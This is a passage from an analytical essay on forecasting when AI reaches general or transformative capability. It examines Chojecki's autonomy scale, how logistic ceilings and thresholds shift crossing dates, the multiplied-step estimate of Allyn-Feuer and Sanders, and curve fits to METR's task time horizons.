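Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, builds a scale of this kind, named after a ranking of civilisations by the energy they can use. The scale scores a system from 0 to 1 on ten components, including planning, memory, coordination with other agents, physical action and economic output. Five levels run from fixed automation at level 0 to "full AGI" at level 4, and superintelligence is level 5. These are the default gates for the two levels nearest general AI.

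| Component | Level 3, "baby AGI" | Level 4, "full AGI" |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Generality | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Planning | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Memory | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Use of tools | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Self-revision | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Coordination | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Accuracy about the world | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Economic output | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Physical action | Optional | Optional |

Some gates concern change over time instead of a single score. A level 4 system must keep improving itself at a minimum rate. It must keep most of its ability as websites and software change, without human repairs. It must also find and install new tools on its own, and the gain from a new tool must disappear when testers disable it.

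Alongside the gates, Chojecki calculates a composite index, a weighted geometric mean of the components. A system that fails a gate can have a higher index than one that passes them all. A software system that scored exactly the level 4 minimum on all nine required components would pass with an index of about 0.79. Another that scored 0.95 on everything except memory, where it scored 0.80, would fail level 4 despite an index of 0.93.

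Gates can also make the overall forecast later than the forecast for any single component. Suppose a forecaster gives each of the nine components a 90% chance of passing its gate by 2030. If the chances are independent, the probability that all nine pass is only 39%. Progress on different abilities tends to be correlated, which raises the figure, but the forecaster then has to estimate that correlation as well as the nine separate chances.

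The scale also includes an optional penalty for uneven systems. It divides the lowest score by the median score, takes the square root, and multiplies the index by the result. For a system with a lowest score of 0.4 and a median of 0.8, the penalty lowers the index by about 29%, in addition to the reduction from the geometric mean.

Some details of Chojecki's scale are inconsistent. One set of memory gates requires that at least 85% of the items a system retrieves be correct and that at most 5% be false. Chojecki defines the false share as whatever remains after the correct share, so the second condition already requires at least 95% correct and makes the first redundant. His illustrative table also gives an index of 0.40 to a system that scores zero for self-revision. That is the plain average of the system's nine scores, but his formula would give it an index of zero. Chojecki labels the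 numbers in the table as synthetic and evaluates no real systems, so forecasters do not yet have measurements on this scale to extrapolate from.

### A proof that every gate opens

Chojecki also offers a theorem that, under certain conditions, a level 3 system will pass all the gates for levels 4 and 5 after using a finite amount of resources, such as computing time and money, to improve itself. If it uses these resources at or above some fixed positive rate, it will pass the gates in finite time.

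Chojecki assumes that any component score below its gate rises by at least some fixed amount per unit of resources. A component with score x, gate θ and a minimum gain of ρ per unit must therefore pass within (θ − x)/ρ units. Suppose generality has to rise from 0.50 to 0.90 and gains at least 0.02 per unit, while memory has to rise from 0.70 to 0.85 and gains at least 0.005. Generality takes at most 20 units and memory at most 30, so both pass within 30 units.

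The assumption, which Chojecki calls axis responsiveness, rules out the stalling that a bottleneck model is meant to investigate. Suppose each unit of resources closes half the remaining gap between memory and a ceiling of 0.80. Memory then goes from 0.70 to 0.75, 0.775 and 0.7875, always rising but never reaching 0.85. Its gains shrink towards zero, so they have no fixed minimum and the theorem doesn't apply. The proof shows that a system will pass every gate if no component can stall below one, but whether a component can stall is an empirical question that the theorem doesn't answer.

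The other conditions assume much of the remaining result. Two assume that a system keeps passing the tests of maintaining itself and adding tools, and another assumes that its lead over human experts keeps growing until it is large enough for level 5.

One condition also conflicts with the index's upper limit of 1. Chojecki assumes that from level 3 onwards the rate of self-improvement, measured as the gain in the index per unit of resources, keeps rising towards its maximum. But if the index stands at 0.6 and gains at least 0.01 per unit, it reaches 1 within 40 units and can't rise further. The condition can therefore hold only for a limited number of units, and a repaired theorem would have to show that the system passes all its gates within that number.

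### How strict should the rule be?

The case for strict rules is that abilities depend on one another. Hendrycks and colleagues note that advanced mathematics needs reasoning as well as mathematical knowledge, and that following a film takes vision, hearing and working memory. They compare a mind to an engine whose weakest part limits its power. Fourati adds evidence from psychology that limited working memory and processing speed can hold back people's reasoning and learning.

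He also cites the finding that people who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in others. That finding is less useful here, for the same reason that human g-loadings are a poor guide to how much weight memory storage should get.

A strict rule is right when a task requires success at every step. If a task has three steps that need different abilities, with independent success rates of 90%, 90% and 30%, the chance of finishing it is about 24%. The average of the three rates, 70%, is far too optimistic. But if a system can do a task in either of two ways, with independent success rates of 90% and 30%, it succeeds 93% of the time, and even the average, 60%, is too strict. Real work contains both kinds of task, so the best value of p depends on the mixture.

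A strict rule also risks counting the same weakness twice. GPT-5 scores 10 out of 10 in mathematics despite its lack of long-term storage, but if the mathematics tests required storage, that lack would already have lowered the score. A strict rule adds information mainly about tasks that combine abilities in ways the separate tests miss, such as a months-long research project.

The case for lenient rules is that people build systems that compensate for a model's weaknesses. Developers use long context in place of stored memories, and they connect a model to a search engine when its recall is unreliable. A recent example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a test in which AI agents explore unfamiliar games. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, the same model scored 62.7% when the test setup erased its reasoning after each move and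 99.9% when it could keep that reasoning.

But keeping notes during a game is much easier than remembering months of work. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that long context takes a lot of compute, can overload a model's attention, and fails on tasks that build up days or weeks of material. They also say that search retrieves facts from a database but doesn't give a system a lasting memory of its own experience. If they are right, memory could be easy to replace in short tasks and nearly impossible in long ones, and no single value of p would describe both.

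Part of the disagreement is about what to test. A model that scores zero for storage without aids may score 50% with a good external memory. Strict and lenient rules would then give more similar results, because there is no zero to penalise. A forecaster who wants to know when AI can do a job should presumably test the whole system, since that is what an employer would use.

Researchers could estimate the exponent p from data. They could measure an outcome outside the index, such as success on month-long projects, for many systems with different strengths and weaknesses, and then find the value of p with which the index best predicts that outcome. Fourati and Chojecki instead chose their rules by argument, so the severity of the bottleneck in their indices is an assumption.

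## How the ceiling and the threshold set the date

In the two-component toy model, memory rose in a straight line, so a single division gave the crossing date. A logistic curve also has an exact formula for the date, which shows how heavily the date can depend on the ceiling and the threshold.

### The crossing date of a logistic curve

Let θ (theta) be the threshold and t* the crossing date. On that date the score equals the threshold:

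L / (1 + exp(−k(t* − m))) = θ

Rearranging gives exp(−k(t* − m)) = (L − θ)/θ. Taking logarithms of both sides then gives

t* = m + (1/k) · ln(θ / (L − θ))

The fraction divides the height of the threshold by the gap between the threshold and the ceiling. If the threshold is half the ceiling, the fraction is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the crossing comes at the midpoint m. With a ceiling of 100 and a growth rate k of 0.8 per year, higher thresholds give these dates:

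| Threshold | θ/(L − θ) | Years after the midpoint | Extra wait if the threshold rises by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 4 | 1.7 | 3 days |
| 90 | 9 | 2.7 | 5 days |
| 95 | 19 | 3.7 | 10 days |
| 99 | 99 | 5.7 | 49 days |

The derivatives give the sensitivity of the date to each choice:

∂t*/∂θ = L / (kθ(L − θ))

∂t*/∂L = −1 / (k(L − θ))

Both derivatives have L − θ in the denominator, so they grow without limit in size as the threshold nears the ceiling. The derivative for the threshold equals 1 divided by the curve's slope at the threshold. Near the ceiling the curve is almost flat, so even a tiny increase in score takes a long time. In this example, each halving of the gap between the threshold and the ceiling adds about 0.9 years.

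Two modellers could therefore agree on the whole curve and still give dates three years apart, because one counts a system as general at 90 and the other at 99. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* attributes much of the apparent disagreement about AGI dates to definitions. The threshold also affects the date in models that don't use a logistic curve. In Burtsev's model without feedback, reaching superintelligence, set at 0.80, takes four times as long as reaching AGI, set at 0.50.

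### Lowering the ceiling

Now hold the threshold at 90 and keep the same midpoint and growth rate, but lower the ceiling.

| Ceiling | Years from the midpoint to a score of 90 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2.7 |
| 95 | 3.6 |
| 91 | 5.6 |
| 90.1 | 8.5 |
| 90 | Never |

Lowering the ceiling from 100 to 95 delays the crossing by less than a year, but lowering it from 91 to 90 prevents it. An average date is therefore a poor summary when the ceiling is uncertain. If a modeller thinks any ceiling between 85 and 100 is equally likely, there is a one-in-three chance that the ceiling is below 90 and the crossing never happens, so the average wait is infinite. The median date is still finite, at about 4.5 years after the midpoint.

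The table also changes the ceiling while holding m and k fixed. A modeller with data would refit the curve for each new ceiling, which would change m and k too. For example, the AGI scores of Hendrycks and colleagues are 27% for GPT-4 (March 2023) and 57% for GPT-5 (August 2025). For any ceiling above 57%, exactly one logistic curve passes through both scores.

| Assumed ceiling | Fitted growth rate per year | Fitted midpoint | Date of reaching 90 |
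|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.53 | January 2025 | March 2029 |
| 95 | 0.55 | November 2024 | Early 2030 |
| 91 | 0.57 | September 2024 | Mid-2032 |
| 90 | 0.58 | August 2024 | Never |

A lower ceiling places the existing scores further along the curve, so the fitted midpoint (m) comes earlier and the growth rate (k) rises, which offsets part of the delay in crossing the threshold. Lowering the ceiling from 100 to 91 delays the crossing by 3.3 years, compared with 4.3 years if m and k are held fixed.

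All four curves fit the two scores perfectly, so the scores give no reason to prefer a date of 2029 over 2032, or over never reaching the threshold. With more scores, a modeller can try to estimate the ceiling too. A modeller could also argue for a ceiling of 77, the highest total possible without further gains in long-term memory or speed, in which case the curve would never reach a threshold of 90.

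### Other curves with the same ceiling

*Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) points out that some S-shaped curves are steepest somewhere other than half their ceiling. A curve's shape matters most near its ceiling, where modellers tend to put their thresholds.

Song (2026), in *AGI and the Limits of Value Production*, uses a different S-curve for the share of labour tasks that AI is technically able to do. Capability A grows exponentially at rate g from a starting value A₀, and the share is 1 − exp(−βA), where β sets how quickly capability turns into automatable tasks. The share reaches a benchmark a at

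t = (1/g) · ln(−ln(1 − a) / (βA₀))

Raising the benchmark from 90% to 99% doubles −ln(1 − a), because 0.01 is the square of 0.1. Reaching the higher benchmark therefore takes one more doubling of capability, or about ten months if g is 0.8 per year. A logistic curve with k = 0.8 takes three years to go from 90% to 99%, although both curves initially grow at the same rate and level off at 100%. The logistic curve takes longer because its remaining gap shrinks at a nearly constant percentage rate near the ceiling, while on Song's curve that rate keeps rising as capability doubles.

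Song chose this formula because it is convenient and has diminishing returns to capability, so the shorter wait follows from that assumption. The model also separates what AI could do from what firms have it do. Firms close this gap gradually, and faster once AI is cheaper than wages, so adoption can reach a threshold years after ability reaches the same one. For example, if AI can already do practically everything and firms close the gap at a continuous rate of 0.5 per year, adoption takes 4.6 years to go from 90% to 99%.

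When a model multiplies curves together, the product can cross a threshold later than either curve would alone, or never cross it. *AI-Native Autonomous Infrastructure (ANAI)* (2026) multiplies a logistic curve for the autonomy of AI by another for how closely infrastructure is coupled to it, and defines the transition as the point where the product crosses a threshold. If the two curves are identical, with ceilings of 1 and k = 0.8, each has to reach about 0.95 for the product to reach 0.9. That takes 3.6 years from the midpoint, compared with 2.7 years for a single curve to reach 0.9. If each curve levels off at 0.9, the product cannot pass 0.81 and never reaches a threshold of 0.85, even though each curve does.

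### Thresholds on a scale without a ceiling

On an unbounded scale with steady exponential growth, the choice of threshold matters much less. If a measure stands at x₀ today and doubles every d years, the wait is

t* = d · log₂(θ / x₀)

Tripling the threshold adds log₂ 3 doublings, or about 1.6, however high the threshold already is. On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 and k = 0.8, going from 1 to 3 takes 1.4 years, as it would under pure exponential growth at that rate, but going from 30 to 90 takes 3.8 years.

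METR relied on this property when it introduced the time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* estimated that even a tenfold measurement error would move the forecast date of a capability by only about two years, which implies a doubling time of about seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that rate, the same error would move the date by about a year, and tripling the threshold would delay it by less than six months.

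The doubling time matters more as the threshold gets further away, because an error in it affects every remaining doubling. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The horizons were less certain, since a systematic error in the task times as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

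A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the current pace. A 10% error in the doubling time shifts the date by less than that unless the threshold is more than 12 doublings away, or about 4,000 times the present value. If METR used more skilled people on the harder tasks, that could change the doubling time itself, but the reanalysis could not test for this. The calculation also does not hold if growth slows towards a ceiling.

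### Waiting for the last component

Under a weakest-component rule, the system crosses when its last component crosses its threshold. Suppose three components share a midpoint, a growth rate of 0.8 and a threshold of 90, but have ceilings of 100, 95 and 91. They cross 2.7, 3.6 and 5.6 years after the midpoint, so the system crosses at 5.6 years. Raising the lowest ceiling to 95 brings that date forward by two years, while raising either of the other ceilings doesn't change it. If any component's ceiling is at or below its threshold, the system never crosses.

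When the component dates are uncertain, the result also depends on how strongly they are correlated. Suppose each of five components has even odds of being ready by a given year. If they are independent, the chance that all five are ready is (1/2)⁵, or about 3%. If they are perfectly correlated, so that either all are ready or none is, the chance is 50%.

Most real cases probably lie in between. For example, every component might benefit from shared luck, such as fast growth in computing power, and also suffer its own setback. A component is ready on time if the shared luck outweighs its setback. If the luck and the setbacks are independent draws from the same distribution, each component has an even chance of being ready on time. All five are ready only when the shared draw is the largest of the six, which has a chance of 1/6. Competition between components can lower the chance, even below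 1/32, if developers advance one ability by taking staff and computing power from another.

A modeller who estimates the most likely date for each component and reports the latest one will usually be too early. Suppose each of the five components has a 50% chance of crossing its threshold by the start of 2035, and its date follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of four years. If the dates are independent, the system has a 50% chance of being ready only when each component has an 87% chance. That happens in mid-2039, four and a half years after the date the modeller would report.

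Correlation matters much less when one component is far behind the rest. If four components each have a 99% chance of being ready and the fifth has a 50% chance, the system's chance of being ready is 48% if the components are independent, and at most 50% however they are correlated.

### Ten steps to transformative AI

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) applied similar arithmetic to events instead of component scores. They wrote the essay for a contest run by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at roughly 10% to 45%. The essay's threshold was demanding. AI had to be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, set at $25 an hour including any robot body, and it had to be in use at scale.

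The essay lists ten necessary steps and gives each a probability on the condition that the earlier ones succeed.

| Step by 2043 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| A way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, capable robots at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Massive growth in chip and power production | 46% | 1.1% |
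| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 0.7% |
| No derailment by AI-caused delay | 90% | 0.7% |
| No derailment by war | 70% | 0.5% |
| No derailment by pandemic | 90% | 0.4% |
| No derailment by depression | 95% | 0.4% |

The lowest figure, 16%, is based on a comparison with the brain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, and gave an 80% chance that AGI would need a rate within a factor of 10,000 of that. They thought computer hardware was about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains, and expected it to improve by no more than about a hundredfold in 15 years. If this step were certain, their final estimate would rise only to 2.5%.

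They acknowledge that almost any framework that multiplies ten probabilities will produce a low number. Ten steps at 58% each give about the same 0.4%. At 79% each they give 10%, and at 93% about half. A forecaster could find any of those figures reasonable for a single step, so small changes in the estimates can move the event from very unlikely to about even odds.

### Objections to the multiplied steps

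Multiplying the probabilities is valid even when the steps aren't independent, provided that each probability assumes the earlier steps have succeeded. For five components that move together, the correct calculation is 1/2 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1, because once one is ready the others must be too. A forecaster who writes 1/2 each time has not updated on the earlier steps. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they did update. For instance, they assumed much faster construction of chip factories and power stations than they would otherwise expect, and higher risks of war and regulation.

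Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum doubted that the essay's estimates had been updated enough. For example, the 5% risk from depressions starts from a historical rate of one every 200 years, which may not apply to an economy that already has very capable AI. The essay also includes separate steps for events that could delay AI, but none for events that could speed it up. It counts a war over Taiwan as a risk, although a war could also lead governments to spend far more on AI.

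Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, objected to treating the steps as separate requirements, because strength in one compensates for weakness in another. Better algorithms need less computing power, and more capable AI can manage with worse robots. He compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five normally distributed quantities is above its mean by requiring each quantity to be above its own mean, which gives 1/32 instead of the correct 1/2.

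The objection is strong against the steps for algorithms, learning and robots, but weaker against the cost step, which already allows for algorithms far more efficient than the brain. Christiano acknowledged this after reading further, but was then unsure what the separate 60% and 40% were supposed to measure. He also argued that a war or a depression makes AGI harder to build but not impossible. The essay allows for this, since its percentages cover only disruptions severe enough to push the date past 2043.

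Critics also objected to the timing. If the five technical steps have only a 1% chance of succeeding by 2043, most of the successes would come just before the deadline. They argued that this leaves little time for a derailment, yet the essay gives derailments a combined chance of 62%. Sanders replied that the derailments come earlier, in a world that would otherwise have been on course to reach AGI. Multiplying the probabilities is then coherent, but the risks should be estimated without assuming that AGI already exists, and some of the essay's arguments about war and regulation do seem to depend on that assumption.

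Long chains of steps also raise a general worry, often called the multiple-stage fallacy. *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* explains that people find moderate probabilities reasonable, so slight underestimates at many steps can combine into a huge one even though no single estimate looks wrong. If ten steps each have a true chance of 90% and a forecaster says 80%, the estimated chance of completing all ten falls from 35% to 11%. Listing alternative routes can cause the opposite error. Ten independent routes with a true chance of 1% each give a 10% chance that at least one works, but rating each at 5% raises the estimate to 40%.

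The estimate depends on the deadline as much as on the steps. Sanders guessed at about 3% for 2053, and the essay gives 41% for 2100. He pictured an S-curve, with progress very unlikely in the short term and more likely later, and thought that 20 years might be too short to reach the steep part. On such a curve, the probability can be very low for one date and substantial for another a few decades later.

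Christiano and Sanders disagreed most about AI that does AI research. Christiano expected it to shorten the timeline radically. Sanders replied that researchers also need time and computing power for experiments, so even a fourfold gain in labour productivity might not change much. If research output is the geometric mean of labour and computing power, a fourfold gain in labour productivity doubles it. Under the minimum rule, the same gain adds nothing once computing power is the bottleneck.

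Forecasts have since moved much closer to Christiano's position. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon, and Mowshowitz sees a substantial chance of AI that fully automates AI research in 2027. These forecasts mostly concern digital work, so they don't directly refute an estimate that also depends on cheap robots and enormous chip production by 2043. But AI that automates research would raise the odds of several steps at once. With 95% each for algorithms and learning, and 80% each for costs, robots and production, the essay's own formula gives 17%, even with every derailment risk unchanged.

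## Can a ceiling be estimated from data?

The AGI scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5 fit logistic curves with any ceiling above 57%, because two points can't determine a curve's ceiling, growth rate and midpoint. A longer series could narrow the range, but only if it reaches the part of the curve where growth slows. METR's time horizons are the best test case, since they cover models from 2019 onwards and researchers have fitted both exponential and logistic curves to them.

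### Growth before the midpoint

Suppose a measure starts at 1 and at first doubles about once a year. The table shows its growth with no ceiling and with ceilings of 1,000 and 100.

| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 16 | 15.8 | 13.9 |
| 6 | 64 | 60 | 39 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 72 |
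| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 91 |

Up to year 3, the three values never differ by more than 7%. By year 10 the largest is 11 times the smallest.

A logistic curve starts out nearly exponential, then falls below that exponential by a percentage equal to the share of its ceiling it has reached. It is 5% lower at 5% of the ceiling and 50% lower at the midpoint. Detecting the ceiling requires measurements with errors smaller than these gaps. METR (2026) estimates a time horizon of 94 minutes for OpenAI's o3, with a confidence interval of 48 to 165 minutes. An error that large could hide the entire slowdown at the midpoint, or make one appear where there is none.

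Adding more models averages out some of the error. But the modeller must also estimate the growth rate from the same data points, and a slightly slower exponential looks much like a curve that has begun to level off.

### How METR fitted an exponential

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) is a revised version of the paper that introduced time horizons. It uses 170 tasks. One of the shortest is to identify which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person about three seconds. A nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run much faster.

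Skilled professionals made over 800 timed attempts, and the researchers took the geometric mean of the successful times as a task's length. For 21 tasks they estimated the length themselves. Each AI agent then tried each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted this curve to its successes and failures:

chance of success = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the agent's time horizon, and β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. With base-2 logarithms and a β of 0.6, the agent succeeds on 65% of tasks half as long as its horizon and 80% of tasks a fifth as long as its horizon.

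Kwa and colleagues then fitted an exponential trend by drawing a straight line through the logarithms of the horizons, plotted against release date. The doubling time was 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. The horizon was 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, and about 110 minutes for o3, released in April 2025. METR later listed o3's horizon as 94 minutes. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter but doubled at almost the same rate.

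The doubling time is more certain than any single model's horizon. If the sample of tasks happens to be easy for AI, every model's horizon comes out too high, but the doubling time hardly changes. A ceiling in minutes would also come out too high, because it is a level rather than a rate.

The shape of the growth curve may also depend on using human time as the scale. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 METR tasks without assuming that difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. They found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Even if ability grew steadily, the horizon could grow faster in the 2-to-30-minute range and slower after it, so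 a slowdown need not mean that a ceiling is near. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially so far.

### A single logistic curve

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons for 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025). The curve's midpoint was 6 June 2025, eight months before they published in February 2026. METR had also tried a logistic curve and, according to the paper, put the midpoint far in the future.

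Ge and colleagues don't report the ceiling, but it must be twice the curve's value at the midpoint. o3 came out seven weeks before the midpoint with a horizon of 94 minutes, and Grok 4 came out five weeks after it with a horizon of 109 minutes. If the curve passes near 100 minutes at the midpoint in early June, the ceiling is near 200 minutes, compared with the 173 minutes that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had already reached.

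They wanted to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, not to produce a rigorous forecast of their own. They call continued exponential growth plausible.

### Two components multiplied together

Their second model splits the horizon into two components:

h = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · r(d))

Here d is the model's release date, b is its base ability, and r is its reasoning ability, which counts only for models trained to reason step by step. Both b and r follow logistic curves, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. Under this rule, a model with no base ability has a horizon of zero however well it reasons, so reasoning ability cannot compensate for missing base ability. A model with no reasoning ability still has the horizon its base ability provides.

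The fitted midpoints are 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. Ge and colleagues suggest that larger models and more data drove the early growth until the cost became prohibitive, and that reasoning drove it after that. The speed-up in 2024 fits this account, though Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

The ceiling on reasoning is the weak point of this model. The reasoning curve's midpoint falls more than six months after the newest release in the data, so the data cover only the left half of the curve, where curves with different ceilings look alike.

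Ge and colleagues also prove a theorem about multiplying any number of such curves. They take k logistic curves with the same growth rate and a ceiling of 1, and space the midpoints evenly, α apart:

f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα), with α at least 2

The product grows exponentially until time 0, in proportion to e^(kx). From time 0 to the last midpoint, it roughly follows exp(−(α/2)(k − x/α)²). After that it plateaus, staying between 1/4 and 1.

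The middle stretch is easier to understand through growth rates, which add up when quantities multiply. Suppose each of three components doubles every 12 months in its early phase. Their product then doubles every 4 months. After the first component levels off, the product takes 6 months to double, and after the second levels off it takes 12. When the third levels off, growth stops. As Ge and colleagues point out, the product's percentage growth is falling all the time, even though the product can look exponential over a short stretch.

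Doubling times in METR's series have been shorter since 2024, but the percentage growth rate of a product of plain logistic curves can never rise. Growth can speed up in the fitted two-component model because it adds the reasoning term to 1, so reasoning contributes almost nothing at first. The theorem therefore supports the plateau better than it explains the earlier growth.

### Which models the error counts

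To compare the curves, Ge and colleagues average the squared differences between each curve and METR's horizons. Judging by their size, these averages appear to be in minutes squared, so their square roots give each curve's typical error in minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Single logistic | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Two components, both logistic | 204 | 14 minutes |
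| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Two components, flexible curves | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Two components, both exponential | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

If a curve's error is measured in minutes and squared, it depends almost entirely on the newest models. Suppose a curve is 20% too low for both GPT-4, which has a time horizon of 5.4 minutes, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which has one of 173 minutes. The curve misses GPT-4 by about 1 minute and the newer model by about 35, so after squaring, the newer model's error counts roughly 1,000 times as much. If the error is measured in logarithms instead, as in METR's fit, the two misses count equally.

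A logistic curve can therefore have a low total squared error while fitting the early data badly. With Ge and colleagues' midpoint, a ceiling of 215 minutes and a growth rate of 3 per year, the curve comes within about 13 minutes of the horizons of all five 2025 models in their data. But it gives GPT-4 a horizon of 16 seconds, which is 20 times too short. That error adds no more to the total squared error than a five-minute error on GPT-5 would.

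Measuring fit by squared error in minutes might suit someone who cares only about the next few months and thinks the early models are irrelevant. Squared error in the logarithm of the horizon is a better test of whether growth has been exponential since 2019, because METR's margins of error are roughly proportional to the horizons. The interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max runs from 81 to 411 minutes, so a typical error of five minutes is no reason to believe in a ceiling.

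The errors also reflect how the researchers fitted each curve. They fitted the single logistic by minimising squared error in minutes, which favours it on that measure. They fitted the two-component models to successes and failures on individual tasks, and METR fitted its curve to logarithms. The two-component exponential is nearly the same as METR's if the reasoning term is close to zero, yet its error is more than eight times larger, so its exponential shape can't be the only reason for the larger error.

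Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that they tested every curve on the same data they used to fit it. The later horizons are a better test.

### The plateau against later models

METR revised its task set in January 2026. This table gives horizons on the original tasks, which Ge and colleagues used, and on the revised ones.

| Model | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
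| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 56 minutes | 60 minutes |
| o3 (April 2025) | 94 minutes | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | 173 minutes | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (spring 2026) | – | About 16 hours |

Claude Opus 4.5 came out days after the last model in Ge and colleagues' data, and its horizon on the original tasks was already about 45% above the ceiling of 200 minutes. The two figures can be compared directly because they are based on the same tasks. But the interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 110 to 1,268 minutes, so this result alone could not rule out a plateau.

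There was some evidence at the time of a plateau in the 80% horizon, but the pause didn't last. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* put Opus 4.5's 80% horizon at only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. If AI could attempt longer tasks but not do them more reliably, the two horizons might have had different ceilings. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 4 hours, about nine times higher, though it was not measured on the original tasks.

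Faster, Please's *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reports that Mythos Preview reached the upper edge of METR's range at 50% success, and that METR warns measurements there are noisy. By November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues had measured horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks. Twenty-seven hours is about eight times the ceiling of the single logistic curve.

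The two-component model lasted longer because its projection stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, so earlier results could hardly distinguish the two. Its ceiling can still be estimated roughly. METR's original trend gives a horizon of about four hours in June 2026, when reasoning reaches its midpoint in the model. Further gains in reasoning can at most double that. If base ability has nearly levelled off by then, the ceiling is about eight hours or less. If base ability has only just passed its own midpoint, it could also double the horizon, for a ceiling of up to 16 hours, which is still below the 27-hour result.

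The exponential forecasts missed as well, some too low and others too high. METR's original trend reaches only about seven hours by November 2026. Extrapolating from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes gives 36 hours with the 131-day doubling time that METR found for models since 2023, and about 90 hours with the 89-day doubling time for models since 2024. An exponential forecast therefore depends on which models the forecaster includes.

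### What the change of tasks does to the comparison

A ceiling fitted on one set of tasks doesn't carry over exactly to another. When METR expanded its task set from 170 tasks to 228, the estimated time horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time for the trend since 2023 also fell, from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

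The three-hour ceiling is too low even with generous allowances. Raising it by 55%, the largest increase among the re-estimated models, gives 310 minutes. Multiplying that by 2.3, the largest systematic error that ErnestScribbler considered, gives about 12 hours, which is less than half of 27 hours. An error in human task times that affected every model equally would raise the old ceiling and the new horizons together.

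The November tasks may be stricter. If the best horizon had doubled every 3.6 months from Mythos Preview's 16 hours in May, it would have reached about 55 hours in November, twice what Kinniment and colleagues found. Noise in the 16-hour estimate, or the difference between public models and a restricted one, could also explain part of that gap.

Without harder tasks, METR's data might have shown a false ceiling. The revised set had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of them. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), which extends the same trend, follows METR's rule of leaving out models with horizons above 16 hours. If a modeller included those models and the tasks were too short to separate them, a logistic curve could fit the data very well, but its ceiling would reflect the limit of the test.

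The horizons are much shorter on work inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents succeeded on 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, up from 23% in March. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. A curve like METR's, fitted to each month's two results, puts the 50% horizon at about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October.

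That October figure is below the ceiling of the single logistic curve, but this doesn't show that the ceiling holds, because 2.2 hours for someone who knows a company's code isn't the same as 2.2 hours on METR's scale. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's own maintainers to fix problems in METR's code. If the same ratio applied at OpenAI, 2.2 hours would correspond to 11 to 40 hours for an outsider. The horizon also doubled in about five months, which is slower than on METR's tasks but shows no plateau.

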